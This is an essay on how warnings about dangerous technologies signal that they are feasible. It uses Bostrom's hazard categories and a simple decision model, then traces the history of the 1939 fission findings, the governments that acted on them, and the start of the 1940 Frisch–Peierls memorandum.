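# How warnings about dangerous technologies reveal that they are feasible

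## What a warning tells people who might build the technology

People who warn about a dangerous technology usually want others to prevent it or prepare defences. To persuade anyone, though, they have to argue that the technology could exist, and often that it would be powerful and fairly easy to make. Someone thinking of building it would want to know the same things. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, a senior figure in al-Qaeda, told a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemy repeatedly expressed concern about how simply they could be made.

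Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when they saw that nuclear fission might yield a bomb. Governments and biologists have faced it over germ weapons and, since 2024, over mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. It also arises with artificial intelligence, where warnings mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. In all these fields, a warning's effect depends heavily on what its readers already believed, so the same text can prompt one government to start a programme and have no effect on another.

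### Information, idea and attention hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information because he thought its dangers were obvious. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a plain summary of his terms, stresses that the hazard is a risk and may never lead to harm. A paper on a dangerous-looking technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe.

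Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes. The most familiar form is detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus or the design drawings of a hydrogen bomb. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create risk, without detailed instructions. His main example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". The qualifier "suitably prepared" is important because a country with physicists, uranium and money can work out the rest, but a reader with none of these cannot.

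An attention hazard is an information hazard in which pointing to an already public idea creates risk by making it stand out. Bostrom counts this as a separate danger because there are countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, and an adversary doesn't have time to investigate them all. Experts who worry in public about one of them help narrow the search. If a country's public debate about defence concentrates on viruses, an adversary may infer that viral weapons are more promising than chemical ones or ordinary explosives. Bostrom adds that the better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more an attacker gains from reading their conclusions.

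So the fact that something is already in the literature does not settle whether repeating it is safe. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* leaves the citations out of one of its paragraphs, arguing that every link to a hazard already in public view makes dangerous technical detail a little easier for everyone to reach. A single citation presumably adds very little, but the argument is about the cumulative effect of many. It is more convincing for technical detail, which takes effort to find, than for a general idea that has been in the newspapers for years.

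Trying to hide an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is worth having and pursue it harder. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in biology when someone tries to restrict a finding at a late stage. The public row spreads the finding and shows hostile readers which approaches the experts fear most. Bostrom does not argue for secrecy as a general policy, and thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

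### Feasibility signals and enabling detail

Bostrom mentions in passing that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help imitators. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had argued this at more length in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He compared research to codebreaking. The most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish, so people trying to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings of characters in with their real messages. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer has the same advantage, and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the only secret about the atomic bomb that might have been worth keeping was that it could be built, and everyone now knew this. Because many countries had able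 scientists and adequate laboratories, he expected others to need only a few years to build one.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. Wiener was also writing about a bomb that had already exploded, which is much stronger evidence than a warning, because people can warn about things that turn out to be impossible. Still, a competent person's warning is some evidence that a technology is feasible. A feasibility signal is anything that raises an observer's estimate that someone can build a technology, or can build it cheaply or soon. Examples include a test explosion, a physicist's worried letter and a rival's large order for an unusual metal. Unlike an information hazard, a feasibility signal can be false, since an exaggerated warning raises the estimates of those who believe it just as an accurate one does.

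The term "feasibility signal" resembles Bostrom's "signaling hazard" but has a different meaning. A signaling hazard arises when a message or an action reveals some hidden quality of its sender. His example is a serious academic who avoids a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would make the academic look like one of them. A feasibility signal reveals something about the technology, whoever sends it. A message can reveal both, as when a company announces that its own system has a dangerous ability. Readers then learn that such a system is possible and that this company is ahead.

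Enabling detail is information that helps someone carry out a project, as opposed to information that it can be done. People who issue warnings often try to make the general point while withholding this detail, as in a case that Lewis and colleagues describe. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that, on their evidence, existing antitoxins did not neutralise. At their request, the journal let them publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database. Readers therefore learned that such a toxin existed but not how to obtain it. Withholding the sequence also meant that few research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings, both on how different the sequence was and on whether the antitoxins worked. The alarm had been at least partly mistaken, and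 withholding the sequence had made that harder to discover.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that scientists seldom write down, may be an important barrier to misuse. Where that barrier is high, a warning can fully convince readers that a technology is feasible without enabling them to build it.

### Four things a reader can learn

A warning can lead readers to believe that the technology is possible, that it is cheap or near, that it is valuable, or that a rival is pursuing it. Warnings usually convey more than one of these ideas, and the combination matters because readers differ in which ones they already believe.

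News that a technology is possible and news that it is cheap or achievable soon are both feasibility signals, but they matter to different actors. The first matters most to an actor with money and staff who had dismissed the technology, while the second matters to actors who already thought it possible but out of their reach. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only states or organisations much like them could build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A small group therefore can't use the news that a weapon is possible until it also learns that a modest laboratory is enough to build it.

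An attacker values a weapon for the harm it does to other people, so a warning that describes casualties to frighten a government into action also describes what would make the weapon useful to an attacker. A technology that might escape its maker's control could harm the maker too, which gives a reader who believes the warning a reason to hold back. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) includes both pressures in a formal model of two competing laboratories. Proof of the danger makes rushing less attractive to the rival, while the hint that the laboratory issuing the warning has made progress makes it more attractive.

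For people who already believe a technology is feasible, the part of a warning most likely to change their minds about building it is the news that a rival is working on it. Believing that a rival may build it first gives them an added motive to build, called the fear effect, which is distinct from the effect of learning that the technology is feasible. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists both effects among the hazards of publishing test results. The results could demonstrate new offensive technologies, which would signal that those technologies are feasible. Developers could also learn from the results that they are falling behind competitors, and might then sacrifice safety to catch up.

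### Who receives it

A private warning goes to readers the warner chooses, often the warner's own government. Rivals are usually the readers the warner least wants to inform. Someone who fears an enemy's weapon may want their own side to have it first, or to have it as a deterrent, in which case the warning is meant to start a new programme at home. Funders rarely build anything, but they decide whether people who want to build get the money, and they may read an alarming account of how powerful a technology could become as a description of what their money could buy.

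Everyone who might build the technology can read a public warning, and each of them knows that the others can too. A government that learns from a newspaper that a weapon is feasible knows that other governments can learn it the same way. Publication can therefore strengthen the fear effect even when the text mentions no rival. Confidential warnings avoid this unless they leak. If one does leak, readers may also infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable, as Bostrom says of clumsy attempts to suppress discussion.

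Readers also differ in what they could have found out alone. Lewis and colleagues argue that people can share an easily discovered hazard widely when the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, since those misusers probably know it or soon will, and defenders benefit. But publicising even an easy idea can be risky when the likely misusers are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would not have thought of it themselves. In 2001, Australian scientists working on mouse control reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox to defeat its vaccine as well. Another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable. Readers with that group's training learned little from the paper, but other readers may have learned more.

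### A simple decision rule

A little arithmetic shows why prior belief matters so much. The rule is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an actor builds if

p × V > C

where p is the actor's believed chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and C is the cost of trying. Let V be 1,000 and C be 50. The actor then builds whenever p is above 0.05. At p = 0.02 the expected value is 20, which is less than the cost, and the actor does not build.

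Suppose a warning now appears. For simplicity, assume the actor is sure to succeed if the technology is feasible, so p is the believed chance that it is feasible. How far p should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the warning was to appear if the technology is feasible than if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A probability of 0.02 is odds of 1 to 49. If the likelihood ratio is 12.25, the odds become 12.25 to 49, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.20. The expected value is now 200, so the actor builds.

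The same warning does not change the decisions of two other actors, one who started out almost certain that the technology was impossible and one who already thought it likely.

| p before the warning | p × V before | p after the warning | p × V after | Decision, with C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.012 | 12 | Does not build either way |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.20 | 200 | Switches to building |
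| 0.60 | 600 | 0.95 | 948 | Builds either way |

With these values, the warning changes the decision only for actors whose initial probability is between roughly 0.004 and 0.05. The actor at 0.60 would have built the technology anyway, so anyone who later found the warning in that actor's files could easily overestimate its influence.

A warning's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the technology is feasible divided by its probability if it isn't, is a rough measure of its credibility. If a person would have raised the alarm either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the warning is very weak evidence of feasibility. The ratio should be much higher for a warning from a specialist who had good reasons to keep quiet. Ten warnings that all rest on the same experiment are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

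If an actor might fail even when the technology is feasible, its p is the chance that the technology is feasible multiplied by the chance that the actor could then make it work. A general warning raises only the first chance. After a warning, an actor might put the chance of feasibility at 0.20 but give its own team only a 0.10 chance of making a feasible technology work. Its p would be 0.02, too low for it to start building. Enabling detail or a good recruit could still change that decision by raising the team's chance of success.

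The other information in a warning can change the actor's estimates of V, the value of success, and C, the cost. If p stays at 0.02 and the actor learns that the project would cost 15 instead of 50, it builds, because the expected value of 20 is now more than the cost. It also builds if the cost stays at 50 but it learns that success would be worth 3,000, which raises the expected value to 60. Attention hazards fit this rule less neatly, because an actor applies it only to options it has thought of, and a public mention may add one. The actor might have judged p, V and C quite accurately years earlier if anyone there had thought to consider the project.

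### Adding the fear effect

So far the actor has no competitors. To add one, let q be the believed chance that a rival builds first and L the loss the actor would suffer if that happened. The actor now builds if

p × (V + qL) > C

The term qL is the expected loss from being beaten. It is inside the bracket because building averts the loss only if the project succeeds. Suppose p = 0.1, V = 200, C = 50 and L = 1,000. When q is 0, the left side is 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is less than C, so the actor does not build. When q is 0.5, the left side is 0.1 × 700 = 70, which is more than C, so the actor builds. The decision changes at q = 0.3. The value of p stays at 0.1 throughout because the actor has learned nothing new about whether the technology would work and still thinks it probably would not.

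When L is very large, a small q is enough, and so is a poor chance of success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They suggest that officials in a race for advanced AI might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

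Fear of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, and so bring about the race that people expected. In terms of the rule, one side's decision to build raises the other side's q, and the other side's response then confirms the first side's fear.

In real cases, p and q are hard to separate. News that a rival has started a project raises q, but it also suggests that the rival's experts think the project can succeed, which should raise p. An actor that started building after such news may have done so for either reason, and its officials may not have known which mattered more.

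Beliefs about rivals can also be wrong. Bostrom recalls that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. He judges the fear unfounded but reasonable given what they knew when the project began. The physicist Richard Feynman thought that this fear had justified his decision to join, but that he failed later by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and could lose the war without one being used. The rule covers the decision to start, and by the time q falls, the other numbers have usually changed too. Suppose that after some years of work the actor above puts p at 0.5 and has only 20 left to spend. Even with the rival gone and q back at 0, the expected value of finishing is 0.5 × 200, or 100, which is more than the remaining 20, so the actor still builds.

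## The fission papers of 1939 and the governments that heard of them

In the last week of April 1939, officials in Germany and Britain began trying to secure supplies of uranium, a metal that mining companies then valued mainly for the radium in its ore. Physicists in both countries had just told them that uranium might yield a new source of power or a new explosive. The physicists were reacting to a short note in the journal *Nature*, in which three researchers in Paris estimated how many neutrons a uranium atom gives off when it splits.

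### Fission and the chain reaction

Neutrons have no electric charge, so the positively charged nucleus of an atom does not repel them, and in the 1930s physicists fired them at one element after another. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, compared this "fission" to a droplet dividing and put the energy released at about 200 million electronvolts, whereas burning one atom of carbon releases about 4 electronvolts.

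A single fission is still far too small to notice, and a useful amount of energy needs more than 10²⁰ of them. The practical way to get so many is a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on a simple product:

k = ν × f

Here ν (nu) is the average number of neutrons released per fission, f is the fraction of those neutrons that split another nucleus, and k is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, about 80 rounds of doubling would split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

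Some neutrons are always lost, because they escape through the surface or because impurities or the uranium itself absorb them without fission. So f, the fraction that cause another fission, is always less than 1, and a chain reaction is impossible unless ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, is well above 1. If ν is 2, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission. At the true value of about 2.5, the required fraction is 40 per cent, and at 3.5 it is about 29 per cent. Experimenters can raise f by purifying their materials and arranging them well, but they can do little to change ν. In early 1939 nobody knew the value of ν, or even whether fission released any neutrons.

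A high number of neutrons per fission (ν) does not by itself make a bomb possible. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, or isotope, of the element. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare isotope. Natural uranium mixed with a light material that slows the neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor, which produces heat. An atomic bomb needs fast neutrons and either nearly pure uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate, or plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered.

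### Two notes from Paris

Before fission was discovered, very few people had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts two in the previous six years, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Within about a week of hearing about fission, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California had each thought of it independently. Lew Kowarski, who worked in Joliot's laboratory, recalled in an interview published by the American Institute of Physics that Hahn and Strassmann's paper arrived in the post on 16 January and that "immediately, everything was understood". These physicists were the kind of suitably prepared developers that Bostrom describes in his definition of an idea hazard.

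They were much less sure that it would work. According to one account, Fermi made a rough calculation of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan, but soon decided that this would never happen because each fission seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews with them, describes how this doubt gave way. In March 1939 Hans von Halban, Joliot and Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The experiment was difficult because they had to detect a few new neutrons among the many they were using to cause fission. Counting the neutrons released per fission was even harder. In a second note, on 22 April, they put the number at between three and four.

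At Columbia University, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had independently found fission neutrons and estimated about two per fission. Szilard and Zinn (1939) published their part of this work on 15 April in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*. A *Memorandum* (1939) dated 23 April, now in the library of the University of California San Diego, described it as "almost certain" that the number was about two. Szilard had tried to persuade the French and American groups to withhold such results, but Joliot chose to publish and the plan collapsed.

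The Columbia estimate of neutrons per fission was too low and the Paris estimate was too high. At two neutrons, as Weart says, a chain reaction looked only barely possible. At three or four it looked likely, and many physicists who read the April note concluded that a chain reaction was a real prospect. The note was a strong signal of feasibility partly because its main number was too high. The physicists were right about the chain reaction, but the error made them more confident than the evidence justified.

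### The letters to Berlin

Within days of the April note, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", meaning a reactor, and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which controlled the universities. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), a study of reactions to the discovery in 1939, reports that the ministry chose Abraham Esau, the head of the national standards bureau, to organise a conference. The conference met on 29 April, a week after the note appeared, and decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. Esau also banned the export of uranium compounds.

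Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote separately to the German War Office on 24 April. According to the extracts in Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Harteck wrote that the new discoveries would probably make possible an explosive "many orders of magnitude more powerful than the conventional one", and that the country which used it first would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others".

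Those two sentences cover most of the decision rule set out earlier. The word "probably" concerns p, the chance of success, and the comparison with ordinary explosives concerns V, the value of having the weapon. The remark about advantage concerns L, the loss to a country whose rival gets the weapon first. Harteck and Groth offered no evidence in these extracts that any other country had started, but their readers hardly needed it, because the evidence for the claim had come from Paris in a journal printed in London, and foreign physicists clearly had the same information. An official who accepted the first sentence could therefore feel the fear effect without being told of a rival program. The extracts give no cost, which nobody could have estimated soundly in April 1939.

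The army put Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics and explosives, in charge of the matter. By the summer he had set up a separate office for nuclear research inside the Army Ordnance Department, despite his superiors' scepticism. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

Harteck and Groth may have needed little prompting from the April note, though Weart and Badash and colleagues both treat it as the trigger for the German letters. The March note had already shown every nuclear physicist what to look for, and two days was very little time to read a journal from London and write to the army.

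### London and Leningrad

In London the physicist George Thomson, of Imperial College, also thought the April note vitally important. He and Lawrence Bragg, who ran the leading British physics laboratory at Cambridge, gave uranium an even chance of becoming a source of power and a much smaller chance of becoming an explosive, but they thought the possibility of an explosive still had to be investigated. On 26 April the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium, whose company Union Minière mined the ore in the Congo. The company had little in stock, having recently shipped a large amount to America, but its president agreed to tell the British about any unusual interest in uranium.

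Thomson began experiments, as did Mark Oliphant at Birmingham. But Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann of Oxford, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had his friend Winston Churchill write to the Air Secretary saying the same. By the autumn, with a war to fight, British scientists were close to abandoning their uranium research.

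The first steps in both countries were therefore cheap. Buying uranium and paying for a few experiments makes sense even when the chance of a weapon is small, and buying the metal also keeps it from a rival. Neither government had decided to build anything. Because of the warnings, they thought the question was worth a modest sum, though some of their own advisers doubted even that.

The Soviet link is harder to establish. Weart says that news of the French work "may" have helped start Soviet nuclear research, and perhaps prompted the letters on uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Academy of Sciences at about this time. Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists were responding to the Paris results. They repeat a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Ord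 dates an official Soviet nuclear programme to 1939, but it lost priority after the German invasion in 1941. The Soviet decision to build a bomb came later and for other reasons.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

American officials had heard about fission before the April note. In March 1939 George Pegram, a dean at Columbia, arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy. Pegram told the Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, though he thought this unlikely. The officers were more interested in an engine that would let submarines stay underwater indefinitely. The Navy offered the Carnegie Institution in Washington $1,500 for research. The institution declined the money because of internal policy but agreed to do the work.

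The better-known approach began as an attempt to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner went to see Albert Einstein because he knew the Belgian queen. At his summer cottage on Long Island, Einstein heard for the first time that a chain reaction was possible. The plan changed when Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to carry a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it. It described a bomb that might destroy a whole port and some of the surrounding territory if carried in by boat and exploded there, but that might well be too heavy to transport by air.

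The letter ended by reporting that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Restricting uranium was one of the first steps German officials took after the April warnings of a possible weapon, and within about three months it had become part of the evidence in an American warning.

Sachs waited until 11 October to see Roosevelt because the outbreak of war occupied the president. Roosevelt ordered action, which led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, an Army representative argued that morale, not new weapons, won wars. Wigner suggested that in that case the Army's procurement budget could be cut, and the officer replied irritably that the scientists would get their money.

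They got $6,000. In its report of 1 November, the committee named an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project for the US government. Briggs reported in February 1940 that the $6,000 had been transferred, and by November of that year the project had spent about $3,200 of it on graphite and cadmium. A $40,000 contract with Columbia followed. By November 1941, more than two years after Einstein signed the letter, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects costing about $300,000 in all, compared with several million dollars for a single radar laboratory.

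Part of the explanation is that Szilard and Einstein asked for very little in their letter. They proposed that someone keep the government informed, look after the supply of ore and help find private money. They did not ask for a federal research budget or a weapons programme, so a small committee was a fair response. Briggs also ran the committee slowly, and Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources.

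Fear of Germany did not speed it up much either. When the committee met on 28 April 1940, its members had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now reserved for uranium research. Such direct news of a rival's project should raise q, the believed chance of being beaten. Those at the meeting generally felt that the work should go faster, but the committee made no definite recommendation, preferring to wait until Columbia had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Most of the people advising the government still thought that a usable bomb was very unlikely, and when p is close to zero, even a very large qL comes to little in the decision rule.

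### What the newspapers printed

None of this was secret in 1939. The *Evening Star* in Washington put fission on its front page on 28 January, two days after Bohr and Fermi described it at a conference there, and the *New York Times* soon wrote that "the possibility of harnessing the energy of the atom crops up again". Badash and colleagues think that the first printed link between fission and explosives came in *Science News Letter* on 11 February, in an article telling readers not to believe that the experiments might blow up the world. At the end of April Bohr told a meeting of the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. One headline read "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast". In May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles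 across.

European publications also discussed the possibility of a nuclear explosion. *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939), published in *Nature* in May, raised the danger while discussing how to keep a reaction under control. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, calculated in a German journal that enough uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in "an exceedingly violent explosion". On the eve of war the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote in the magazine *Discovery* that the bomb must be made if it was physically possible, and made in America sooner than in Germany. He saw no ethical problem because there was no secret. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

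Many people heard the idea, but hardly any acted on it. The public had been hearing about atomic energy for decades. The chemist Frederick Soddy had warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells had written a novel about atomic bombs in 1914. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the subject as "moonshine" in 1933. People had made such predictions whether or not they knew of any way to fulfil them, so another article about the destruction of New York was poor evidence that a bomb was feasible. The fission neutrons were much better evidence, but it took a physicist to tell the difference. That is probably why the letters from Joos, Harteck, Groth and Thomson got a response within days, while newspaper reports of the same bomb had little effect.

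Most physicists also believed that a bomb was possible in principle but not yet practical. In a discussion at Princeton on 16 April, Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". Even Szilard, who was more worried than almost anyone, wrote at the end of March that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane. Joliot's group expected industrial power from reactors long before any weapon, although they filed a patent on an explosive charge in May. Physicists were right to doubt that a bomb made from tons of natural uranium would work, and nobody had seriously considered separating uranium-235 in quantity. American physicists also expected that the job would take longer than the coming war, and that someone else would do it. These doubts were about the team's chance of success and the cost, so further proof that a chain reaction was possible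 would not have removed them.

### Would governments have heard anyway?

In the French notes, Joliot's group published a measurement, as physicists normally do, rather than a warning. They thought the military danger remote. The warnings came later, from readers who saw what the measurement implied and privately told their own governments. The 1939 case is therefore better evidence of how news of a technology's feasibility spreads than of what happens when someone publishes a warning, because the people who passed the news on added the military meaning themselves.

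Governments probably would not have remained ignorant for very long if the French had waited to publish. The Columbia group's papers were already in print, Fermi had briefed the Navy in March, and Flügge could presumably have done much the same calculation with the American figures. Badash and colleagues think a bomb project was likely even without Einstein's letter, and the same reasoning applies to the April note. Bohr made a similar objection at the time. He doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts when so much was already public.

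However, the result was less inevitable in the short run than it looks now, because only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment when the French published. The Columbia estimate of two neutrons would also have made a weaker case to a ministry. Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war began in September, so a result held back for five months in 1939 might have stayed unpublished for years. But American journals kept printing fission papers until mid-1940, and German physicists could read them. On balance, the April note probably brought official attention forward by weeks or months in Germany and Britain, and it is hard to argue that it did so by years.

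### Why Germany did not build a bomb

An early and credible warning was not enough to produce a weapons programme in Germany. The country was among the first to receive a warning, and it had excellent physicists and an army office for the work. From 1940 it also controlled the world's only large heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway. Heavy water is one of the few materials that slow neutrons without absorbing many of them.

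Germany never started a programme to build a bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, trace the decision through the army's papers. In December 1941, as the situation on the Russian front worsened, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army decided to hand the uranium project back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In a report prepared for a review in February 1942, Army Ordnance listed producing a nuclear explosive as possible future work, but said its prospects could not yet be reliably assessed. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying for a bomb was futile and put the money into the V-2 rocket. The uranium work continued as a small research programme aimed mainly at building a reactor.

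He was declining a very large increase in spending. The whole German nuclear programme cost around 10 million marks, while the American bomb project eventually cost about 2 billion dollars and the V-2 about 2 billion marks, which Popp and colleagues estimate was a similar burden on each economy. They judge that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 only if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940. By 1942 it was too late, although nobody in Berlin could have known the exact timetable.

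Historians disagree about why nobody pressed for a larger effort earlier. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, argues that a wonder weapon was a low priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and that once the war turned, the army needed weapons it could use soon. Popp and colleagues put more weight on a gap in the physics. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in Britain in 1940 how a bomb would function, how much material it would need and what it would do, but the German scientists never did. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent physicist, gave the explosive about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. Officials therefore had no sound basis for committing a large part of the economy to a bomb.

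The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An army that expects to win quickly does not ask its physicists for a bomb design, and without a design it cannot tell whether a bomb would take four years or forty. The sharper disagreement is about the scientists' effort. Walker holds that, in one sense of the word, they did "try", since they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did no work on the fast-neutron reaction that a bomb requires.

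In June 1940 the Americans Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published evidence that uranium-238, after absorbing a neutron, turns into new elements. A physicist who knew the theory of fission could infer that one of them, later called plutonium, would probably work as bomb material and be far easier to separate than uranium-235. German scientists read the paper and made this inference. Army Ordnance praised the idea in the introduction and conclusion of its 1942 report, but Popp and colleagues found that nobody on the project had acted on it in the meantime.

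Technical details may have mattered more. In 1940 Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The figure was very low, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. Pegram asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists got a high figure from their own graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Popp and colleagues reply that the German measurement was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities, and that heavy water was therefore the right choice. But the Germans would at least have learned from a published American figure that purer graphite was worth looking for.

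The scientists' own explanations come from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten of them in 1945. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes their conversations after they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they had convinced the authorities that the thing could be done, and had received large funds for the first time, but would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. He also suggested that they had not wanted to succeed, which Erich Bagge, a fellow detainee, privately called absurd as a description of the whole group. The claim of reluctance deserves less trust than the claim about time, because the men were speaking after the fact with reputations to protect, and the documents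 of 1942 support only the claim about time.

Their first reaction to the news is perhaps better evidence than their explanations. Heisenberg did not believe it and suggested that the story came from "some dilettante in America". A belief that a bomb would take too long for anyone to build lowers two terms in the decision rule: the chance of succeeding and the chance that a rival will succeed first. Harteck and Groth had told the army in 1939 that the first country to have the explosive would gain an unsurpassable advantage. That was a strong reason to hurry only for someone who thought a country might have it before the war ended.

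Germany's enemies did not know about its decision. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme, but this was not conclusive because open publication might be a deception. Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on an atomic bomb without the German project and credible reports of it. If he is right, the letters of April 1939 contributed more to an American bomb than to a German one, although the news from Berlin that reached the Uranium Committee a year later was not enough on its own to make it act.

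## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940

In early 1940, most physicists who thought about an atomic bomb imagined one made of several tons of natural uranium. It would have been too heavy for any aeroplane, so the letter Einstein signed in August 1939 described a bomb arriving by boat. It probably would not have exploded with much force either. A chain reaction in natural uranium depends on slow neutrons, and the energy released as it builds up would stop it early. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, gave this explanation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (1979).

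Bohr and a few others had thought about pure uranium-235, but Bohr expected that separating enough of it would occupy an entire country. Laboratories had separated isotopes only in micrograms or milligrams. If a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, the details hardly seemed worth working out. In March 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission a year earlier, wrote a secret memorandum for the British government arguing that about a pound might be enough.

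### A question about the pure isotope

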